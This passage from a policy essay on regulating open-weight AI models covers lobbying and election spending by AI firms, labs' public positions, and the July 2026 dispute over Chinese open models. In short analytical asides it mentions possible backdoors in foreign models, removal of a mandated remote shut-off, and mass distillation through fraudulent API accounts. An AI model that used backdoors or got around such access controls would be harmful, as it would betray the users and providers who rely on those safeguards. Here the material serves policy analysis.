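Officials could also act before publication by requiring a licence, which would raise the question *Bernstein* left open. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends free-speech protections for any licensing system. The case for treating weights as speech is weaker than it was for Bernstein's code, because programmers can read source code and follow its ideas, but nobody can read trillions of parameters that way. Even so, a licensing law with clear criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a court would be harder to abuse than the encryption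 rules were.

### How far the comparison goes

The argument from foreign availability applies well to AI. An American ban on publishing weights in December 2026 would leave Kimi K3.1 Pro online, just as an American export ban in 1999 could not stop a customer from buying strong encryption in Germany. Lawfare reports that a Chinese lab released an open model the day after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic. Just Security concludes that export controls may gain time but cannot determine who leads in AI once open weights have spread worldwide.

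As with encryption, officials should judge foreign availability by what the best foreign product can do rather than by how many products exist. Dozens of weak Chinese models would not justify permitting an American one that could help someone make a biological weapon. Foreign availability also depends on timing. If an American lab were about to publish a model six months ahead of every foreign one, delaying it could have some value even though a rival would eventually catch up.

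The comparison is much weaker on the kind of harm involved. Encryption mainly protects information. Criminals can use it to hide evidence, and some malicious software uses it to lock victims' files, but a capable AI model can find a flaw in a hospital's network or plan an attack, which encryption cannot do. AI also lacks encryption's built-in advantage for the defender. Moving from a 40-bit to a 128-bit key multiplies the work of an attacker who tries every key by 2⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶, with little extra work for the user. A more capable AI model can help attackers find flaws as well as help defenders repair them.

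This difference potentially makes the case for restricting AI stronger than the case for restricting encryption was. Delaying the spread of encryption gave intelligence agencies more time to read messages, but it kept ordinary users exposed. If software companies used the time to repair flaws, delaying a dangerous open-weight model could instead protect those users.

If a law required every open-weight model to contain a mechanism for switching it off remotely, criminals could try to remove it from their own copies, as Blaze bypassed the government's access to Clipper calls. Hospitals and companies that left it in place would be exposed to any attacker who learned to trigger it.

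## What AI companies have spent and asked for

Unlike the jurors in Litton's lawsuit against AT&T, officials rarely see a company's internal documents. They have to judge AI companies by lobbying reports, election filings, and the letters and comments in which companies ask for particular rules. The spending records are more precise, but the requests are better evidence of whom a company wants a rule to burden.

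### What lobbying reports leave out

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies that employ lobbyists report to Congress every three months. They give the approximate amount they spent, the lobbyists' names, the subjects and bills the lobbyists worked on, and which houses of Congress and agencies they contacted. Companies don't have to give their position on a bill, so Nvidia and Anthropic could list the same export-control bill even if they were lobbying on opposite sides. They also don't have to name the officials they met or describe the changes they wanted.

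Each report also gives a single total for all subjects. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) mentions export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among the subjects Anthropic lobbied on in the second quarter of 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, lists cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement for Anthropic and OpenAI in the same quarter. These subjects don't show how much either company spent on open-weight models, or whether its lobbyists raised them at all. Reporting by Axios did show that both labs were warning policymakers about such models.

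The reports also generally leave out advertising, research grants and lobbying of state governments, though states have passed most of the American laws on frontier AI.

### How much the companies spent

The largest technology companies still spend the most on federal lobbying, but the AI labs' spending is growing much faster. The table gives totals for the first half of 2026. Most come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of reporting by the Financial Times. Meta's total is an estimate based on its second-quarter spending of $5.99 million, which Stan reports was 15 percent less than in the first quarter.

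| Company | January–June 2026 | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | About $13 million | Fell in the second quarter |
| Google | About $6.5 million | Similar to earlier years |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | Similar to earlier years |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled in a year |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled in a year |

Nvidia spent $1.25 million on lobbying in the second quarter, slightly more than OpenAI and less than Anthropic. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). It had spent $5.8 million in the same quarter a year earlier, according to *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (Axios, 2025).

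*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published in October 2026 by the government watchdog group POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter. That was 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier. The three companies had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

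POGO's percentages imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Stan's figures for them add up to $4.42 million. The difference may be because POGO added the fees of outside lobbying firms, which companies normally include in their own totals. Combining the two sets of figures into one series would show a much steeper rise than either source supports.

Counts of AI lobbying across the economy are even rougher. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* says Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. Since clients don't divide their spending by subject, some of that money probably paid for work on other issues.

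Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, in the first quarter of 2026. Alphabet alone had 88. Thirty of the 307 worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies, so companies on opposite sides of the dispute over open weights may have hired the same firm.

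These sums are small for a leading lab. Anthropic's lobbying in the first half of 2026 cost less than 0.1 percent of its positive cash flow for the same period. A lab could easily spend that much whether it sincerely feared open weights or only wanted to protect its subscriptions.

### What companies tell agencies in writing

Companies have to explain their positions when they respond to an agency's request for comments, and the public can read most of these comments. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used such comments to look for what Wendy Wagner calls information capture, in which industry overwhelms officials with technical material.

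They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. After removing very short comments, duplicates and unreadable files, they had 2,664 left. They used a language model to extract citations and checked its accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand. They then compared how often different kinds of commenter cited research, laws, government documents and websites, adjusting for the length of each comment.

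In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if businesses were overwhelming officials with evidence. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses, which suggests that some companies leave the formal arguments to their associations.

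Businesses were also not unusual in citing their own work. Thirty-eight commenters, including 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities, made 55 percent of all self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39 percent for universities. Tran and colleagues treat the peer-review result as a lead for further study.

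The researchers conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone allow information capture. But Wagner was worried about volume, and comparing comments of equal length cannot detect a company that writes far more than anyone else. The researchers also removed reports that commenters attached, which could contain some of the technical material that burdens officials.

The study does not measure influence either, because many of the 40 proposals and requests had not led to a regulation. Tran and colleagues point out that companies have much larger advantages in lobbying, the press and congressional testimony. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed were also much more concerned about agenda-setting than about information overload.

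### Rival election committees

AI companies' owners and executives have spent far more on elections than the companies have on lobbying. Much of the money went to super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. The Center campaigns for limits on such spending.

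Leading the Future, one of the two dominant AI super PAC networks, wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in both OpenAI and Mistral, which publishes open weights. Light regulation could save both companies money, so this is the kind of alliance Carpenter and Moss expect to produce corrosive capture.

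Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave it $1 million. Anthropic has also given money to a linked nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that none of it goes towards elections. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) puts the total at $40 million in two gifts. The condition may matter less than it appears to, because a group that receives money for its non-election work can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

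AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier AI. The table combines figures from Stan and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
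| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary | Buckhout lost the general election |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost the general election |

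Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The networks became more cautious after that primary. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The November results are weak evidence about what voters think of AI safety rules. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) attributes part of their success to anger about data centres. Candidates backed by either network could have lost for reasons unrelated to their views on regulation. The money may still have affected policy despite the losses, because a legislator who saw what Bores faced might decide to avoid the subject.

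### Cheap talk and costly positions

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and the listener cannot check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk by an expert with a stake in the listener's decision.

In a simple version of their model, a lab knows how dangerous open-weight models are and an official does not. The danger, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The official wants the strictness of the rule to equal θ, but the lab wants θ + b, where b is the lab's bias. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual rule and the one it wants.

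The lab cannot convincingly report the exact danger. If the official believed it, the lab would gain by exaggerating, and the official knows that. But the lab can credibly indicate a rough range. The largest possible number of ranges, N, is the largest whole number that satisfies

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

If b is 0.1, the lab can send two meaningful messages, "low" for a danger below 0.3 and "high" for anything above. The official responds to "low" with a rule of strictness 0.15 and to "high" with one of 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the danger is exactly 0.3, the lab wants a strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from both rules, so it gains nothing by lying. If b is 0.25 or more, the official learns nothing from the lab's message.

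A chipmaker that wants a weaker rule than the official does is biased in the opposite direction, and the same reasoning applies to its reassurances. Officials should expect only rough information from either side, and less of it the further a company's interests are from the public's. Independent tests would help because officials could use them to check a company's claims.

A position is better evidence of motive when it loses the speaker money or freedom. For a company, the relevant loss is what it expects to lose by taking the position or by getting the rule, not what it spends on promoting the rule, since it would also pay lobbyists to win a profitable one. A company may still come out ahead under a rule that binds it if the rule reduces competition enough.

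### Positions from 2023 to 2026

The table lists some of the main requests the five companies made, publicly and privately, before the summer 2026 dispute over Chinese models. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

| Date | Company | Position | Effect on the company itself |
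|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI and Microsoft | Proposed US licences for the most capable models | Would bind them |
| June 2023 | OpenAI | News emerged that it had asked the EU not to class general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves | Sought lighter duties |
| June 2024 | Meta | Objected to California's Senate Bill 1047 | Sought to avoid duties |
| July–August 2024 | Anthropic | Asked for weaker enforcement in the same bill, then gave it qualified support | Sought lighter duties, then accepted some |
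| August 2024 | OpenAI | Opposed the bill and asked for federal rules instead | Sought to avoid state duties |
| January–February 2025 | Nvidia and Microsoft | Nvidia opposed the Biden administration's chip export rule; Microsoft asked for looser limits | Sought to protect sales |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Asked for restrictions on some Chinese models and relief from state AI laws | Would burden rivals; sought an exemption |
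| April 2025 | Anthropic | Supported the export rule | Would bind it modestly and burden Chinese rivals more |
| July 2025 | Meta | Refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which the other three AI developers signed | Avoided a commitment |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Asked California to accept compliance with the EU code or a federal agreement in place of state duties | Sought an alternative to state duties |
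| September 2025 | Anthropic | Endorsed Senate Bill 53 | Would bind it |
| December 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Supported the RAISE Act when the governor signed it | Bound them, but was already becoming law |
| By July 2026 | Anthropic | Endorsed the stricter version of a Massachusetts safety bill | Would bind it |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Endorsed a weaker version | Would bind it less |

OpenAI's record shows why officials should compare speeches with specific requests. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate committee that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable models. The proposal required little of OpenAI because there was no such bill to comply with. In June, Time published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials the previous year. In it, the company argued that its language model GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, although people could use it for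 high-risk purposes. The two positions were compatible, since Altman was proposing licences for much stronger models, but the private request concerned a law that was about to apply to OpenAI's own products.

The European Parliament's version of the AI Act did not class all general-purpose models as high-risk. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar treatment, so it is hard to know how much OpenAI's paper influenced the text.

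#### Senate Bill 1047

OpenAI's opposition to Senate Bill 1047 is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that closed labs support safety rules to burden open-weight competitors. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models adopt safety plans and take responsibility for some serious harms. Meta warned that this would discourage companies from releasing open models, so OpenAI had a reason to support the bill if it mainly wanted to weaken Meta. OpenAI may, however, have decided that the bill would hurt its own business more than weaker competition would help it.

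In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed new agency from the bill and to rely more on penalties after harm had occurred. Legislators adopted several of its suggestions, which lightened the burden the bill would place on it. Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain.

#### A request aimed at rivals

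OpenAI made its March 2025 request in a public comment on the Trump administration's AI plan. It described the Chinese lab DeepSeek as state-controlled and proposed that countries wanting full access to American chips should ban Chinese models that created privacy and security risks. A spokesperson later said that OpenAI was not asking to restrict people's use of models like DeepSeek, and that the proposal concerned the data centres of countries buying American chips.

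In the same document, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws for companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. It was requesting both a restriction on competitors and fewer legal duties for itself. Neither request would have hurt the company if granted, so its stated reasons would need support from other evidence, though the security risks could still have been real.

#### State safety laws

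Anthropic's endorsement of Senate Bill 53 is somewhat better evidence of sincerity, because the law restricted Anthropic's freedom to change its practices. But the company said the bill would formalise its existing practices, so the added cost was small. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so it gave Anthropic little protection from start-ups. It might, however, have raised costs for large rivals that had done less safety work.

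OpenAI gave up even less by supporting the RAISE Act in December 2025, since the governor was already signing it. Anthropic supported it at the same stage. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had criticised an earlier version that June for being too broad and for the burden it might place on smaller companies. A firm trying to shut out start-ups would be unlikely to raise that second objection, but Anthropic gave up little by raising it, because the rule would have bound Anthropic too.

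Brockman, meanwhile, was funding Leading the Future, which went on to spend millions against one of the act's authors. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes the committees backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz as trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. Brockman's donations are not a company position, but they are a reason not to infer from OpenAI's public support for the law that everyone in charge wanted it.

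In Massachusetts, the two labs supported different versions of the same bill. According to Axios, Anthropic's preferred version required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports of the results, and it let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. The version OpenAI endorsed a few weeks later had none of these provisions.

Anthropic chose the version that would place stricter requirements on it, which makes this one of the most costly positions in the table. But its competitors would have faced the same tests, and a large lab can spread the cost of testing over far more revenue than a small one. Independent testing would still have allowed open weights, since a tester can examine a model before or after publication. If Anthropic's only aim had been to stop open release, a duty to monitor every user would have served that aim much better.

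### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reported, from a Financial Times story, that some technologists blamed the ban on the company's own warnings, especially those about Mythos.

The Financial Times counted words in official statements, social media posts and articles by Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman. In 2026, five of every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 from OpenAI and Altman. The count does not separate arguments for restrictions from arguments against them. It also cannot show that the warnings caused the order, because officials could have become worried by testing the models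 themselves.

The Commerce Department later eased the block, according to Tech Policy Press. While it lasted, Anthropic could not sell its best models to foreign customers. Supporters of the company could cite this as proof that its warnings were sincere, arguing that no company would deliberately talk itself out of so much business to gain a commercial advantage.

The weakness of this defence is the word "deliberately", because a cost is evidence of a speaker's motive only to the extent that the speaker expected it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an order would cost a lab $2 billion. If the lab thought its warnings had a 10 percent chance of causing such an order, it accepted an expected loss of $200 million by speaking. If the lab never considered that possibility, it accepted no loss, and the order shows only that it misjudged the government's response.

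Anthropic had some reason to expect restrictions. It had supported export controls on the weights of closed models in 2025, so it knew that officials might treat its products as a security matter. But those controls would still have let it sell access to most foreign customers, and a ban on foreign users went much further. Warnings can also help a company commercially, because calling a model dangerous advertises its capabilities. A company might have accepted a small risk of regulation for that publicity.

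Anthropic's statements after the order are more informative than the order itself, because by then the company knew its warnings might cost it revenue. It kept giving them, and in July Amodei published the statement about the difficulty of applying guardrails to open-weight models. But that warning mainly concerned competitors' products, so it put much less of Anthropic's revenue at risk than another warning about Mythos would have.

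## The July 2026 dispute over Chinese open-weight models

Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on July 16, 2026, and promised to publish the weights on July 27. The model started a dispute before the public could download it. Between those dates, American officials considered restricting Chinese models, critics accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting a ban, and much of the AI industry signed a letter defending open weights.

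Scientific American dates the unveiling of Kimi K3 to July 17, but Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) dates it to Thursday, July 16. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, or building the parts of a program that users see. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that the lead over models like Kimi K3 had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5 months. Fortune (2026) reported that the release rattled investors. Anthropic had a lot at stake because it had reached a valuation of $965 billion in May and was preparing to go public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

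### Ball's prediction and Sacks's accusation

Within days, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" in a widely discussed post about Kimi K3. As Nathan Lambert explains the reasoning in Interconnects, free models cut closed labs' profit margins, which leaves the labs less to reinvest and makes investors less willing to fund them. Lambert agrees that this would slow frontier AI, but he welcomes the slowdown because it would give society more time to prepare for new capabilities. Stout doubts that free models deter investment, since companies built Android and much of the cloud industry on Linux, which is free.

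Ball's argument is about investment rather than safety. Ball treats closed labs' profits as a public benefit because those profits fund better models, an objection that would apply to a harmless free model as much as to a dangerous one.

Ball did not expect a ban, and called talk of banning open source "one of the dumber motifs of AI policy discussion", according to The Decoder. He predicted that the Trump administration would instead make Chinese models legally risky to use. The Federal Reserve, for example, could warn of possible backdoors, hidden weaknesses that let an outsider interfere with a system. Even poorly founded warnings would work if they created enough doubt to put off regulated companies.

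If officials issued such a warning without evidence, to steer customers away from Chinese models, it would be a pretext. Ball was predicting this, not requesting it, though the outcome would have suited his employer. Stout objects that the warning would protect American firms without anyone having to prove what a trade complaint requires, such as prices below cost and injury to domestic producers.

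David Sacks told Axios on July 17 that the danger lay partly in "companies seeking regulatory capture". Two days later he wrote on X that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", as Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported. Ball's post is at odds with that accusation, but one executive's public opinion is poor evidence of what a company's lobbyists ask for.

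Capture also requires a change in policy, and so far policy had not changed. According to Axios, officials had considered several restrictions in 2025 besides adding Chinese labs to the Entity List. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office discussed an official warning much like the one Ball later predicted. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. The Commerce Department circulated draft rules based on its supply-chain powers. Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked all of these proposals. If closed labs were behind any of them, their rent-seeking had failed. By July 2026 some of the opponents had left the White House, so a new attempt had a better chance.

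### What the labs told officials

On July 22, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Lichtenberg (2026) also wrote that the two companies had warned Washington about strong Chinese open models. Neither reported that the companies had asked for a ban.

One anonymous source close to the administration made a much stronger allegation, telling Axios that leading AI labs or their allies approached officials every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. Axios did not say which labs, and an "ally" could be an investor or a think tank with its own reasons. The source was not a neutral observer, having also complained that the restrictions under discussion would have a chilling effect on American companies that rely on Chinese models.

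The labs were more guarded in public. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework for evaluating new models. The company did not explain how the framework would treat open weights. Anthropic's Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 465* that the gap between the controllable frontier and a "lawless openly diffused frontier" was shrinking.

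A lab would be two-faced if it asked officials for a ban in private and denied it in public, but not if it privately warned them about a danger it also describes in public. The anonymous source's account is consistent with two-faced conduct, but is too vague to establish it against either company.

### Pressure for and against a ban

Supporters of a ban wanted to prevent a crippling cybersecurity incident and preserve the American lead, according to Forlini (2026). On July 22 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, gave them another argument. He said the government had information that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale and had used export-controlled Nvidia servers accessed through Thailand. The alleged wrongdoing, as Stout points out, was fraudulent access to an API and the use of smuggled chips, and Moonshot could have done both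 while keeping its weights secret.

The same day, nearly 200 start-ups and other companies wrote to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kratsios through the newly formed Little Tech Association. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, which they said would put hundreds of start-ups out of business and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies knew their own costs better than officials did, but they also had a reason to exaggerate the harm. Many could have switched to another model, so the number of failures would have depended on how much more the replacement cost.

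### The industry letter

On July 24, Jensen Huang used his first post on X to share a letter defending open models. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories. They said open weights made AI cheaper, strengthened competition and kept customers from depending on one provider. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks", including the developer's loss of control, but argued that defenders needed models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers could find and fix flaws. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions", expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, and invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools.

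OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic were not among the letter's first signatories. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend of July 25–26. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), published on August 2, can obscure this delay because it lists both companies under July 24 among those Huang rallied to sign. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories. A day later, the version on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gave a larger number.

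| Date | Signatories | Who had joined |
|---|---|---|
| July 24 | 25 | Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and others |
| July 27 | Dozens, according to Axios | OpenAI and Google |
| August 2 | 235, according to Willison | Amazon |
| August 3 | More than 270, according to Microsoft | Still not Anthropic |

Signing the letter committed OpenAI to very little. A company can oppose "premature" restrictions and support others later, and TechRadar called the letter vague enough to read in several ways. The passage on distillation was also compatible with OpenAI's earlier warnings against the practice, because the signatories defended distillation as a common technique but accepted that the law should deal with "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models".

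### Anthropic's statement

On July 27, the day Moonshot had promised to publish the weights, Amodei wrote in an Anthropic statement that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that such a ban would not address either of his two main fears.

Amodei's greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. Open weights make no difference to this danger, because China could train a model in secret and give it only to its army. He also fears that people will use models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. Open weights may increase these risks, but he thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He acknowledged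 that a ban would protect companies like Anthropic from competition, and said this had never been his goal.

This reasoning covers attacks that people carry out with a model, but not harm to the businesses using it. If a Chinese model contained a backdoor, a legitimate American company could be the victim. A ban on use might prevent that, although inspecting the model or keeping it out of sensitive systems could do so with fewer drawbacks.

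Amodei proposed three measures instead of a ban:

- **Chip controls.** The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling. Amodei argued that China cannot build stronger models than America's without American chips.
- **Action against industrial-scale distillation.** Distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese labs partly evade chip controls.
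- **Mandatory safety testing.** Developers of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have them tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei said the testing would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate at least on biological weapons.

Anthropic could profit from the first two measures, chip controls and action against distillation, even without a ban. Amodei wrote that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. If the two measures restored the earlier lead of six to nine months, closed labs would have three or four more months to sell each new model before a free rival caught up. The chip controls would reduce Nvidia's sales. Testing would impose costs on Anthropic, but it would also apply to the strongest open-weight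 models.

Amodei had nevertheless rejected a ban while officials were considering one, even though it was the measure that would have most directly protected Anthropic's American sales. If he thought he might persuade them, he was giving up a chance at that protection. If he expected them to reject a ban anyway, he was giving up less, though the statement would still make it awkward for Anthropic to support one later.

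### Would Amodei's measures spoil open models?

Masnick (2026) replied on the blog Techdirt on July 29, under a headline accusing Anthropic of wanting to ban "Everything That Makes Them Good". Masnick described distillation as learning from another model's observed results and said that calling it theft was nonsense. Masnick added that the frontier labs had themselves trained on whatever they could find, and that Anthropic had paid a large settlement over pirated books. Masnick also compared open-weight models to Linux, arguing that if developers worldwide were going to build the next generation of software on a free model, American restrictions would only ensure that the model was foreign.

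The headline is wrong about much of what makes open models useful. Chip controls and action against distillation would not stop a hospital from running a published model on its own machines, or a researcher from modifying it. But they could make new Chinese models less capable, so Masnick is right that users could lose something valuable.

The size of that loss depends partly on how much Moonshot relied on distillation. Masnick doubted that it could have distilled Fable 5, which had been on the market only briefly and was offline for part of that time. Lambert thought distillation had contributed little to Kimi K3. If they are right, a crackdown would hurt Chinese open models little, which weakens both Masnick's objection and Amodei's reason for wanting one. If Kratsios is right, a crackdown would slow Chinese labs more, and users would lose more.

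Anthropic had disclosed that three Chinese labs, including Moonshot, made more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Stout argues that protecting labs from competition would reduce their incentive to detect such accounts themselves. A law against fraudulent mass access would not restrict ordinary distillation, but open-model advocates told Axios that a law treating all distillation as theft could restrict even independently developed models.

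Masnick's headline could prove most accurate about mandatory testing, because Amodei did not say what should happen to a model that failed. If passing required safeguards that users could not remove, probably no current open-weight model would pass, and the test would amount to a ban on the strongest ones. If the test measured dangerous abilities, developers could respond by removing those abilities, as Moonshot later tried to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amodei favoured using tests to determine whether open models were riskier, which is compatible with either rule.

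### The signatories' interests

The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed that the three leading labs missing from the original letter would gain most from a crackdown. The companies that signed also had interests at stake. Besides Nvidia and Microsoft, they came to include CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out processors, and Together AI and Fireworks AI, which run open models for customers. DoorDash, one of the companies in the House investigation of Chinese models, also signed, as did Lambert's Interconnects, whose analysis of Kimi K3 criticised restrictions on open weights.

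The letter asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers. If the government paid for it, much of the money would go to companies that had signed the letter. Researchers do need computing power, so the subsidy might still be worthwhile, but Nvidia's support is not evidence that it is.

Meta's position is harder to explain by immediate commercial interest. Lambert's July ranking of the leading models did not mark Meta's entry, Muse Spark 1.1, as open-weight, so Meta was defending a practice that it apparently no longer followed with its best model. It might have wanted to return to open release, or to keep rivals' models cheap, so its position is only modest evidence that it acted on principle.

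The letter did not mention China, although the threat of restrictions on Chinese models had prompted it. The general wording made it easier for start-ups that depended on Kimi to sign alongside companies such as Nvidia, whose open-weight models might gain users if Chinese ones became unavailable.

The signatories drew on cybersecurity to argue that access helps defenders, since Hugging Face had just used an open-weight model to investigate a real intrusion. They did not discuss biology, which Amodei gave as an example of a field where attackers could have the advantage. More than 270 signatures are not enough to establish which side would benefit more there, particularly when so many of the organisations sell or use similar products.

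### What signing and refusing reveal

According to Masnick, OpenAI and Google reconsidered after news coverage focused on their absence from the letter. Signing under that pressure is weak evidence of a company's motives. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) judged that some of the American measures might help OpenAI and Anthropic compete but would do very little to govern what AI can do. OpenAI could still benefit from such measures even though it signed the letter.

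Anthropic's refusal is slightly more informative. A company interested only in protection could have signed, avoided the criticism and gone on lobbying in private. But it might also have refused, to avoid weakening the case for restrictions. Suppose an official thinks at first that Anthropic is equally likely to be sincere or purely commercial. If a sincere lab would refuse 80 percent of the time and a purely commercial one 50 percent, the refusal raises the probability of sincerity to

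0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62.

These figures are invented, but a refusal that either kind of lab might plausibly make cannot move a careful official very far.

Evidence about the private meetings could change the estimate much more. If the proposals that Axios's source described exist in writing, their dates and authors would show whether a lab asked for a ban, and their wording would show whether it wanted to stop dangerous models or only Chinese ones. Officials would still have to determine how dangerous Kimi K3 was.

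## Tests for telling a safety rule from protection

Officials seldom find out what a company asked for in private, but they can often judge a safety rule without knowing. Trade negotiators had to find a way to do this, because a government that bans a foreign food as unsafe may be protecting its people from harm, its farmers from competition, or both.

### Health rules in trade law

The World Trade Organization (WTO) deals with such bans through the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*. The agreement covers pests, diseases and contaminated food, so it would not apply to a ban on AI models, but its three main requirements would suit one:

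- A country must base its rule on an assessment of the risk, and may not keep the rule without sufficient scientific evidence.
- It must not demand arbitrarily different levels of protection in different situations if the result is discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.
- It must not restrict trade more than necessary. A rule fails this requirement if another one is reasonably available, gives the protection the country has chosen and is significantly less restrictive.

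Each country may choose its own level of protection from risk, even one higher than international standards provide. A country may adopt a provisional rule when there is too little evidence for a proper assessment, but it must then look for better evidence and review the rule within a reasonable time.

#### Hormones in beef

The European Communities, a forerunner of the EU, banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada complained, and a WTO panel ruled against the ban in 1997, but the Europeans appealed.

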